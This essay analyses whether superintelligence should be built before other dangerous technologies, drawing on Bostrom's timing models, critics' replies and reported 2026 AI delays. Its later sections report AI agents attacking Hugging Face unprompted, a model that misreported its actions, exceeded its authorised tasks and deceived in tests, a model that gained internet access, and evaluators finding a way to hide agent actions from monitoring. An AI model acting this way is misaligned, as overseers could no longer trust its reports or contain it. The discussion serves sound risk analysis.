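In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's account, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it loses value quickly, people should not risk their lives for more of it. But they should accept a much larger total risk if the AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra consumption. Houlden extended the model in 2024 to include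 economic growth without AI and the possibility that pausing or investing in safety reduces the danger.

Jones's model treats AI as a state risk, which continues for as long as the AI runs, whereas the superintelligence-first argument treats it as one dangerous step followed by safety. If an apparently aligned superintelligence could still fail in any later year, the argument would lose much of its appeal. People would be exchanging one yearly risk for another, and they would need to know which was larger.

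### The Great Filter

A higher background risk would shorten the best wait in most of these models. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, reports Kenzi Amodei's argument that Bostrom underestimated this risk. Bostrom thought fast progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable, largely because he judged the state risks of a world without AI to be small compared with the step risk of creating it.

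Amodei's argument starts from the fact that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen any sign of an alien civilisation. So there must be at least one step between the birth of a star and the spread of a civilisation through space that almost nothing gets past, which is known as the Great Filter. If that step was the origin of life, humanity has already passed it, but if it is still ahead, humanity will probably fail there as others did. Some reasoning about observers makes a future filter more likely, because people are more likely to find themselves at humanity's present stage if it is easy to reach.

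A hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate for the filter, because if it spread through space turning matter into paperclips, it would be just as visible as the civilisation it had destroyed. So if the filter lies ahead, it is probably something that destroys civilisations before they build superintelligence, such as an engineered pathogen or a danger nobody has thought of. Amodei thought people should worry less about AI and more about everything else.

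Readers found weaknesses in several steps. A superintelligence might kill everyone on its own planet, perhaps with grey goo, without ever going into space. A friendly one might choose to keep its probes inconspicuous. The best reply was that known dangers, even combined, don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which makes it more likely that the filter is in the past.

Even if the argument is right, it is a doubtful reason to hurry. If a successful superintelligence makes a civilisation visible from far away, then no civilisation within view has succeeded, including any that rushed to build it. A filter that strong would leave humanity with very poor odds whichever technology came first. The waiting rule also needs a yearly figure for the risk, and the argument doesn't provide one.

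### Counting only people alive today

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom instead measured the expected remaining years of life of people who already exist, so ordinary deaths during a delay count against waiting. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average, which makes their chance of dying about 2.5 per cent a year. He also assumed that after a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

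His simplest model has only two options, launching now or never. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better on this measure whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is so high mainly because it assumes that a successful launch would give people 1,400 years of life. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of AI risk. This is a fair answer to the claim that a 10 per cent risk must shorten people's lives on average, but it doesn't show that anybody should accept a 97 per cent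 risk. He also said that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading.

The next model allows waiting. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *k*, and people's yearly death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it, the best wait is

(1/*k*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if that is negative. The table shows some of his results. It includes one correction from a reader, who recalculated the published figures and found that one of them should be about 31.4 years instead of 14.3.

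| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

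Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the danger soon becomes small, and when it is slow, people die during the wait while the danger barely falls. Long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate.

His formula gives a wait of zero years for the earlier example, where the risk from AI starts at 30 per cent and falls by about a twentieth each year. The earlier calculation, which considered humanity's survival and used a background risk of 0.2 per cent a year, gave a wait of 41 years. Both calculations assume the same danger from AI and the same speed of safety work. The answers differ because the loss from each year of waiting is 0.2 per cent in the earlier calculation and 2.5 per cent in his. Nearly all of the 2.5 per cent consists of deaths that would not threaten humanity's existence.

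Other dangerous technologies therefore make little difference to these results. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Adding a 0.2 per cent yearly danger from pathogens and nanotechnology to the ordinary death rate shortens the wait only to about 8.8 years. The main figures are thus of little help in deciding whether superintelligence should come before those technologies.

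### How sensitive the results are

Bostrom tried several changes to the assumptions. When the risk is a constant 50 per cent, assuming that people care 3 per cent less about each later year changes the best plan from launching now to never launching. Assuming that life after a successful launch is also twice as good changes it back. He then allowed for people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is then after 8.4 years, when the risk of extinction is still about 21 per cent. A planner concerned only with humanity's survival, facing a background risk of 0.1 per cent and similar progress, would wait until the danger was about 1 per cent.

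His more elaborate models distinguish the years before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas, from a pause after it is ready. He expected a burst of progress once researchers could examine the finished system instead of guessing what it would be like. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for one year, then 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

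Many of the best pauses lasted 3.6 months or 1.3 years, largely because he had assumed that progress would slow down at those points. The general idea is more plausible than the exact figures. If researchers learn most from the real system, a year of delay just before launch is worth more than a year now. In some scenarios it was even best to hurry the early stage to reach this productive period sooner.

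Bostrom also considered a launch whose risk is unknown but can be tested. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raised the risk, because good results made it reasonable to launch earlier. He pointed out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to stop when a system fails.

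Changes in the outside world could matter more. A new anti-ageing treatment would make waiting less harmful, since more people would live to see a safer launch. But systems just short of AGI might spread biological weapons or provoke a war, which would make a long pause at that stage more dangerous. Doubling the death rate during the pause shortened the best waiting times, though usually not by much. A much larger increase in danger would shorten them more, and could revive the old argument that superintelligence would protect people from other technologies.

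### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper's conclusion reckless. He had long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk and was dismayed that Bostrom had published a calculation that leaves out future generations. Bostrom openly acknowledges the omission, but Häggström thought this let Bostrom defend the conclusion as a mere exercise if challenged, while readers took it as advice. He argued that Bostrom was responsible for the choice of what to publish now and what to postpone, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the postponed work did.

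His other objection was that the models measure people's well-being and leave out most of what they want. He suspected that most ordinary people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Häggström thought it unacceptably paternalistic to reply that they have misunderstood their own interests, when the chance of killing everyone might be 95 per cent. He thought the builders should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complained that Bostrom never mentioned consent.

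The objection about consent is strong, and it would remain even with a better estimate of life expectancy. The comparison with surgery is misleading here because a heart patient can refuse the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails. Old and sick people also have more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people do, as Bostrom acknowledged, so no single launch date can suit everybody.

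Several readers made similar criticisms when Bostrom posted the paper online. Jan Kulveit objected that people want things the calculation does not count, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he did not think the viewpoint was the correct one or endorse it all things considered, but that it was worth working out separately because it might be part of a more plausible view. He compared including it in such a view to giving it a group of seats in a "moral parliament". He added that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours speed. On who should decide, he said that analysing a choice does not imply taking it away from the patient.

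Another critic found indifference to future people monstrous. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. That is probably true, but, as the critic responded, caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any. Bostrom answered that his earlier papers had worked out the opposite viewpoint, which is even further from how governments behave, and that philosophers commonly explore one position at a time. This is a good defence of writing the paper, but a weaker defence of a few sentences in it that drop the qualification, such as the claim that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence.

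One reader tested how much the viewpoint matters by adding to the waiting model the assumption that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 per cent initial risk and 10 per cent yearly progress, the launch moved from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Every launch date in the test became at least four years later. So someone who accepts nearly all of Bostrom's assumptions and cares only a little about people not yet born could still want to wait much longer.

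Another reader complained that Bostrom had examined what would happen if other medical advances made people live much longer, but not how likely this was. This matters because the long lifespans that justify the gamble might be available without it. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait optimal. He noted that such progress had been slow so far, but didn't estimate its probability.

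He had also planned to work out the best timing for minimising existential risk. He set that part aside to keep the paper from getting even longer, and said it might never get done.

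## The objection that everything then depends on alignment

An aligned superintelligence might protect people from nanotechnology and engineered pathogens, but an unaligned one could kill everyone. Building superintelligence first therefore stakes humanity's survival on alignment, which may be the hardest problem of all. This objection combines four claims:

1. Aligning a superintelligence is harder than defending against any one of the other technologies.
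2. People could not correct a failure.
3. Haste makes failure more likely.
4. An unaligned superintelligence would use nanotechnology and biology as its own tools, so a failure would bring back the dangers that the plan was meant to remove.

Den Otter made an early version of the claim about difficulty in 1999, writing that people might escape from nanotechnology but not from a hostile Power. The philosopher Agar (2016), who rejects the objection, later explained the difficulty more clearly in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*. He compared controlling a superintelligence to playing a complex strategy game against a vastly more intelligent opponent. Even if a move looks excellent to the human players, they should expect the opponent to have an answer. He took his examples from Bostrom's 2014 book. A computer cut off from the outside world might send radio signals by moving electrons around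 its circuits. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. A virus does not think up countermeasures, so a vaccine that works against it will usually keep working until the virus mutates or somebody redesigns it.

That makes the claim plausible, but nobody has proved it. People do not know how to align a superintelligence, but they do not know how to build an active shield either, and some pathogens may have no good defence.

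Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the first superintelligence could probably stop anyone from interfering with its goals. In an extended abstract on AI arms races from around 2011, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Stuart Armstrong thought that even a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed billions would probably leave enough people to rebuild civilisation. They did not expect survivors if AI systems killed billions.

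They also argued that haste is dangerous because developers in an arms race might not be able to abandon dangerous ways of building AI in favour of safer ones. They thought that with plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort, people could make that switch and so very probably avoid an accidental catastrophe.

The claim about tools follows from Bostrom's expectation that the first superintelligence would quickly develop molecular manufacturing itself. It rules out the hope that a failed superintelligence would leave people no worse off than before, with only the problem of nanotechnology still to solve. But it does not make failure more likely, and the calculations already count a failed launch as a catastrophe.

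### One bet or several

Critics of building superintelligence first often say that it puts all of humanity's eggs in one basket. Spreading risk makes sense for an investor, who loses only a tenth of the money if it is divided equally between ten companies and one fails. But humanity has to survive every one of these dangers, because surviving two of them gains it nothing if the third kills everybody.

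Suppose three technologies each carry an independent 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and building superintelligence carries a 25 per cent risk but removes the other three risks if it succeeds.

| What humanity faces | Calculation | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| The three risks only | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 72.9% |
| Superintelligence first | 0.75 | 75.0% |
| The three risks, then superintelligence | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.75 | 54.7% |

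The single gamble is the best of the three options, even though it carries by far the largest individual risk. It remains better than facing the three other risks as long as its own risk is below 27.1 per cent. Concentrating the danger in one place is therefore not a fault in itself, and the objection holds only if delay would make superintelligence safer or people can avoid building it.

With these figures, facing all three risks first would be worse than launching immediately, even if the delay made superintelligence perfectly safe, because the chance of surviving all three is only 72.9 per cent. If a shorter delay exposed people to only one of the three risks, waiting would be better as long as the risk from superintelligence fell below 16.7 per cent. A longer delay could also be better if the initial risk from superintelligence were higher. If it were 40 per cent, launching first would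 give a 60 per cent chance of survival, and facing all three risks first would be better if the delay reduced the risk from superintelligence to below 17.7 per cent.

The example also assumes that the three risks are independent. If the same world war would cause all three, they would tend to happen together or not at all. If they always did, the chance of surviving all three would be 90 per cent instead of 72.9. People who could avoid superintelligence altogether should then do so.

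A single large risk is also worth investigating before anyone takes it. Suppose the 25 per cent figure is the average of two equally likely risks, 5 per cent and 45 per cent. Launching without finding out which is correct gives a 75 per cent chance of survival. If tests could reveal the true risk, people could launch if it was 5 per cent and live with the three other risks if it was 45 per cent. This would raise their chance of survival to about 84 per cent.

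### Whether people can avoid the gamble

Bostrom answered in 2003 that people will probably have to take the "gamble of superintelligence no matter what". If so, they cannot choose to face only the three other risks.

Shulman and Armstrong argued that a ban would be hard to enforce. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and large specialised equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers. To verify a treaty, inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every member country. A country that secretly built a superintelligence might become strong enough to ignore any punishment. Governments would also find it politically difficult to give up the economic and medical benefits of each small advance in AI to prevent a distant and unfamiliar danger.

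But they also thought states had much stronger reasons to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence has been stable enough that one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat to the others, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A country that develops AI that can rapidly improve itself endangers everyone, either through an accident or by becoming powerful enough to dominate the rest.

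Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely.

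Of Amodei's three reasons, only the one about authoritarian states is relevant to whether the gamble can be avoided, and a worldwide agreement would answer it. The AI policy blogger thezvi noticed this, and in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would not, his other two reasons would have to justify continuing on their own.

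For now, a worldwide ban looks unlikely. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected even Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back China and keep control in American hands. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which falls far short of a treaty that would stop either of them. This supports Bostrom's prediction for the next few years, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do after a serious disaster.

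Even if the gamble is inevitable, people may be able to change its odds. Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they are willing or required to hold one back.

### Agar's case that delay postpones the solution

Agar's argument is more ambitious, because he thinks that ordinary AI research will solve the control problem and that stopping the research would only delay the solution.

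He thought the control problem was like improving batteries, an unsolved problem that people could reasonably expect to solve by continuing their existing work. In 2016, nobody could make a battery that would drive a car 600 kilometres on one charge, but battery designers had good reason to expect success if they kept doing the same kind of work. He contrasted this with bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous period, which would require a time machine. No existing technology was leading towards one, so he thought it would be foolish to start building cages for the animal.

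Agar also thought that Bostrom's examples show only that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to exterminate humanity. They do not show that AI research is likely to produce a machine with that goal. If the only strategy were to outwit a hostile superintelligence, delay would not help much, and people would have to abandon AI completely. But Agar expected engineers to prevent the hostile goal from forming.

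His reason was that agency, the ability to make plans and act on them, comes in degrees. He cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Computers can beat the world's best chess players but have had much more difficulty making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could give Christchurch as an answer but could not plan a visit there.

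Agar therefore expected the first machines with goals of their own to be "clumsy agents". Suppose a machine that analyses data on cancer decides to give people cancer. It would have to persuade them to smoke more or use sunbeds, and somebody would notice. Programmers could then change its goals. They would do this many times as machines became more capable, giving people plenty of "do overs" before they faced a superintelligence. By then there might be many such machines, and the others could restrain any that turned out badly.

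Much depends on whether designers can detect bad goals early. If a car stops after 400 kilometres, its designers can see that the battery has failed, but a machine whose goal is power might behave well while it is weak, because waiting would gain it more power. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that many ways of making decisions could look benevolent in safety tests and become harmful only once the system was powerful.

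If each new generation of machines lets engineers find and remove half of the remaining flaws that show up in weak systems, about 3 per cent of those flaws will be left after five generations. But this process never removes flaws that appear only in a system strong enough to defeat its makers. Agar's argument works if such flaws are rare or if researchers can find them by examining the system's inner workings instead of its behaviour.

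The forecast Agar offers in reply to the objection also fits badly with the plan to build superintelligence first. If people need many rounds of correction, they should allow enough time for each, which would favour steady and rather slow progress. If many machines of similar strength keep one another in check, none of them is a singleton. That may help alignment, but it removes the single powerful protector that the argument relies on to control nanotechnology and pathogens.

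The benefits he described don't require superintelligence either. His main example was a proposed system that would search huge amounts of medical data for patterns in how cancers develop and respond to treatment. He noted that much of AI's potential benefit comes from tools like this, which solve problems too complex for people. He compared the risk of going further to the risk of a heart attack on a morning jog, which healthy people reasonably accept. But a jogger can get fit in other ways, and people may likewise be able to get better cancer treatments without building a machine that makes its own plans.

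### What an arms race does to caution

Shulman and Armstrong's work on arms races gives another reason to doubt that developers would use their do-overs. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union did so in 1949, and Britain, France and China had followed by 1964. A lead of a few years in nuclear weapons did not let the United States dominate the world permanently, but a similar lead in AI that rapidly speeds up research might. If research became twenty times faster, a six-month lead would be worth ten years of ordinary progress.

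A prize that large encourages developers to take risks, because the winner gets most of the benefit but shares the danger with everyone else in the world. Developers can move faster by giving AI systems more computing power to think faster or run many more copies, but people can then no longer supervise the systems in detail. The systems would have to make more decisions on their own in unfamiliar situations, which makes them harder to predict.

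The least careful developer is also likely to set the pace. Suppose ten developers can each build a superintelligence, and each has a one in ten chance of badly underestimating its danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches too early is 65 per cent. Shulman and Armstrong expected the lead to go to those with the most optimistic estimates or the most careless attitudes. They also outlined a mathematical model in which the risk of an accident depends on the number of competitors, how much luck affects their progress, how much speed they gain by accepting more danger, and how strongly they want the first AI to be safe.

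The history of nuclear weapons is not conclusive evidence of how leaders would behave if pursuing a decisive weapon carried a serious risk of killing everyone. Nobody faced that choice with the first atomic bomb, because the scientists who built it calculated that it was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere.

Amodei thinks competition can also make developers more careful. Anthropic instructs new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he wrote that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He conceded that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Thezvi objects that Anthropic's rivals then join the race towards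 superintelligence as well as the one towards better safety practices, which is a bad trade if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

Shulman and Armstrong saw one possible way out of the race. If an early AI system gave some countries a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, they could use that advantage to enforce safety rules and "go slow" afterwards. This resembles Goertzel's plan for an AI Nanny and has the same weakness, which is that people would have to make the early system safe during the race.

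### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky eventually took the objection more seriously than almost anyone. In 1999 and 2000 he wanted an AI as soon as possible, almost regardless of its goals. By the middle of the decade he was warning against that kind of confidence. He began a draft chapter on AI by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it" (Yudkowsky, 2006).

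In the finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) still favoured AI before nanotechnology if other things were equal, but it now had to be a Friendly AI. He argued that the order in which people should face the two problems depends on whether solving one helps with the other, not on how difficult each is. A Friendly AI would help people deal with nanotechnology, but he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone make an AI Friendly.

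This answers the claim that alignment is the harder problem, but only if people must eventually solve both problems and waiting doesn't make them better at alignment, so that they face the same difficulty in either order. He had already given up the belief that made waiting useless, which was that a superintelligence would be benevolent if benevolence was possible at all.

He also described an easy case, in which people could reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the Friendly ones revocable power. People could then choose their allies, much as Agar hoped. In the hard case, the future would depend mainly on the first AI to become intelligent enough, because it might need only a short time to develop nanotechnology or something equally powerful.

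The institute he had helped to found also changed its emphasis. It originally set out to create a self-improving AI, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's term for machines repeatedly making themselves smarter.

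By 2025 Yudkowsky no longer wanted anyone to build a superintelligence soon. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argued that one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers now train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, so they cannot choose exactly what goals a system will have. Methods that seem to work on weak systems would also have to work the first time on a system powerful enough to defeat humanity.

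His new position follows from a much higher estimate of the danger, so he can hold it without rejecting the old argument about order. If a superintelligence launched today had a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, humanity would have a 5 per cent chance of survival. If the world instead banned superintelligence for fifty years, with a 1 per cent risk of extinction from other causes each year, and the danger from superintelligence fell to 30 per cent by the end, the chance of survival would be about 42 per cent. Even if fifty years of work only reduced the danger from 95 to 90 per cent, waiting would still be slightly better.

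Readers have some reason to be cautious about this estimate, because Yudkowsky was also very confident about nanotechnology in 1999, and his dates were badly wrong. On the other hand, he abandoned a plan to which he had devoted years of his life, after thinking about alignment for much longer than he had when he made the plan. His change of mind is some evidence that the problem is harder than it first looks, but the evidence is fairly weak, since others who have worked on AI for many years, including Amodei, still think that developers can make AI safe.

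### What extra time buys

Whether waiting helps was almost entirely a matter of speculation until 2026, when AI companies began to delay some of their own work. Those delays provide a little evidence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei explained why he had come to favour a slower pace. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that there was plenty to learn from current models about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believed that an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

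Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which made progress much faster. And in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the target had nothing to do with their task. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned group of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

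The attack partly supports Agar. People discovered the bad behaviour while the agents were still too weak to do much harm, so they had a chance to correct it. If Amodei's forecast is right, however, the period in which mistakes do little harm may be short.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted developers to use the extra time for more careful operations, alignment, longer testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Interpretability is especially relevant to flaws that do not show in the behaviour of weak systems. He gave no figures for how much any of this would help, and as the head of an AI company he has an interest in a policy that lets development continue.

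But a short delay does not have to help much to be worthwhile. If the danger of superintelligence is 25 per cent and the background risk is 1 per cent a year, a two-year delay is worthwhile under the waiting rule if it lowers the danger below about 23.5 per cent. If the background risk is 3 per cent a year, the danger must fall below about 20.3 per cent. Both are much smaller improvements than the word "greatly" in Amodei's claim suggests.

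OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives less support to the idea that alignment improves with capability. The company had planned to release it in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

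According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model persistent enough to get past obstacles while keeping it within its permitted limits. If so, some of the work that makes models more useful also makes them harder to control, and Agar cannot count on ordinary progress to solve the problem. OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model.

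The episode shows that tests can find serious faults and that a company will sometimes act on them at a commercial cost. But OpenAI had already trained and run the model when it cancelled the public release, and with a real superintelligence, a decision at that stage might come too late. The model's deception was also visible, so catching it gives little assurance that tests would catch a model that could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

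OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The short delay therefore improved containment, but it did not necessarily change the models' goals, and the fixes would need to hold against far more capable systems. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this.

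Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide better evidence about alignment itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they tested whether AI systems could invent training methods and choose training data to correct ten kinds of failure in a model, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They measured progress with several public safety tests. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

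The improvements also appeared on a test that the automated researchers had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the systems human researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results. If progress like this continues, AI could do much of the work of aligning its successors, as one would expect from Agar's argument, and a year of delay could allow far more alignment research than it does now. That would also strengthen the case for delaying once researchers have capable systems to work with, instead of stopping earlier.

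The paper's title limits it to well-characterised failures, which are those people already recognise and can measure. The objection is mainly about failures that nobody has recognised, or that a system hides until it is powerful. A superintelligence could also differ in size from the models in the experiment by much more than a factor of 4.7. The same kind of automated research can make AI more capable, so it gives people more time for safety only if they can direct more of it to alignment than to capabilities.

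Amodei's second essay, from the end of November, proposes a way to do this. When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones, he wants the law to bar developers from using it to improve the next generation for an initial 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers could still use it for safety work during that time, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. He would also let regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though he did not specify the levels.

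Anthropic has begun testing a shorter wait of 14 days after training finishes, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It intends to wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei described the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

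Thezvi complained that Amodei still had not explained why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects the company to notice and stop if it cannot. Placing outside evaluators in AI companies could help with the second problem, but thezvi wrote that the companies were not giving them all the access that "employee-like" implies, partly to protect trade secrets.

Nobody has yet measured what the six weeks will achieve. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, lowering a 25 per cent danger by just under a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to justify a delay of that length. That seems a modest target for a hundred extra people. But a pause at one company delays superintelligence only if that company would have built it first, or if its rivals slow down too.

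## When one technology brings on another

Developing one technology often hastens another, a link that Bostrom's 2014 book calls a technology coupling. One technology may be a necessary step towards the other, or the other may be such an obvious application that somebody is almost certain to build it. The argument about order treats the technologies as separate and assumes that people can put them in sequence, but a funder who speeds up a safe technology may get a dangerous one as well.

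Couplings matter most for premise 4, that the other technologies would not reduce the risk from superintelligence. Nanotechnology, for example, could lead to a safer or a more dangerous kind of superintelligence. The premise is false if any of the other technologies leads to a safer kind. If one leads to a more dangerous kind, the premise is true but omits a further reason to want superintelligence first.

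### From assemblers to brute-force AI

Yudkowsky's fallback plan, a crude seed AI, needed the very powerful computers that assemblers could build. He expected these "nanocomputers" to be one of the first products of nanotechnology, and thought people might even need them to get assemblers working. If nanotechnology came first, superintelligence would then follow almost as soon as the computers were ready, leaving little time to prepare.

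He saw this as a rescue, because at the time he wanted almost any kind of superintelligence. It looks much worse to anyone who cares about alignment. With enough computing power, builders can search through enormous numbers of programs until they find one that works, without understanding why. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought that more powerful hardware would probably increase the danger for this reason. Such hardware would also leave people less time to respond to an AI that was improving itself, make it harder to limit the hardware the AI could reach, and let small, less careful projects compete. The one possible benefit he saw was that a faster takeover by one system would make a singleton more likely.

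Suppose that nanotechnology carries a risk of 1 per cent a year and superintelligence follows it after two years. If the risk from superintelligence is still 20 per cent, humanity's chance of survival is about 78.4 per cent, almost as good as the 79.2 per cent in the earlier example where superintelligence came first. If brute-force methods raise the risk from superintelligence to 30 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 68.6 per cent. Nearly all of that loss comes from more dangerous superintelligence rather than from nanowar. Bostrom did not give this reason for wanting superintelligence first in his 2003 argument.

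The argument that nanotechnology would hasten AI by supplying computing power has less force today, because ordinary chips have already supplied much of that power. The largest AI data centres now have hundreds of thousands of chips, each able to perform more than 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Without any molecular assemblers, that brings them close to the 10²¹ operations a second that Yudkowsky wanted for creating AI by brute force. Developers use these data centres to train systems that they only partly understand. Assemblers could still increase the danger by giving small groups that much computing power.

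### The uploading exception

Bostrom's exception to premise 4 was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. To copy a brain, researchers need to know how its cells are connected and how each one behaves. Tiny machines might be able to record this from inside a living brain. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a successful upload would keep the original person's memories, skills and values, so nobody would have to work out how to write human values into a machine.

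But Yudkowsky's estimates suggest that nanotechnology would help AI before it helped uploading. He expected nanocomputers very early and uploading about four years after the first assembler. In the meantime, anybody with a nanocomputer could try to build an AI by brute force. The exception therefore works only if people hold back from building AI until uploading is ready, and people with that much self-control might not need nanotechnology to come first.

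Yudkowsky also doubted that uploading was worth the trouble, because he thought it probably made no difference whether a mature mind had started as a human baby or as a "baby AI". He argued that even if minds that began as humans were nicer, sabotaging AI projects so that uploading could come first would make both AI and uploading less likely and nanowar more likely. This argument depended on his belief that nanowar was close.

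An uploaded person could also be dangerous. Bostrom included a "take-over by a transcending upload" among his existential risks. The first upload might redesign itself repeatedly, as a seed AI would. If this happened suddenly, one person would become far more intelligent than everyone else and could stop others from uploading. The future might then reflect the preferences of a single egoist. Uploading would give a machine the values of one particular human, and those values might not survive the redesign.

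### Brain-inspired AI on the way to emulation

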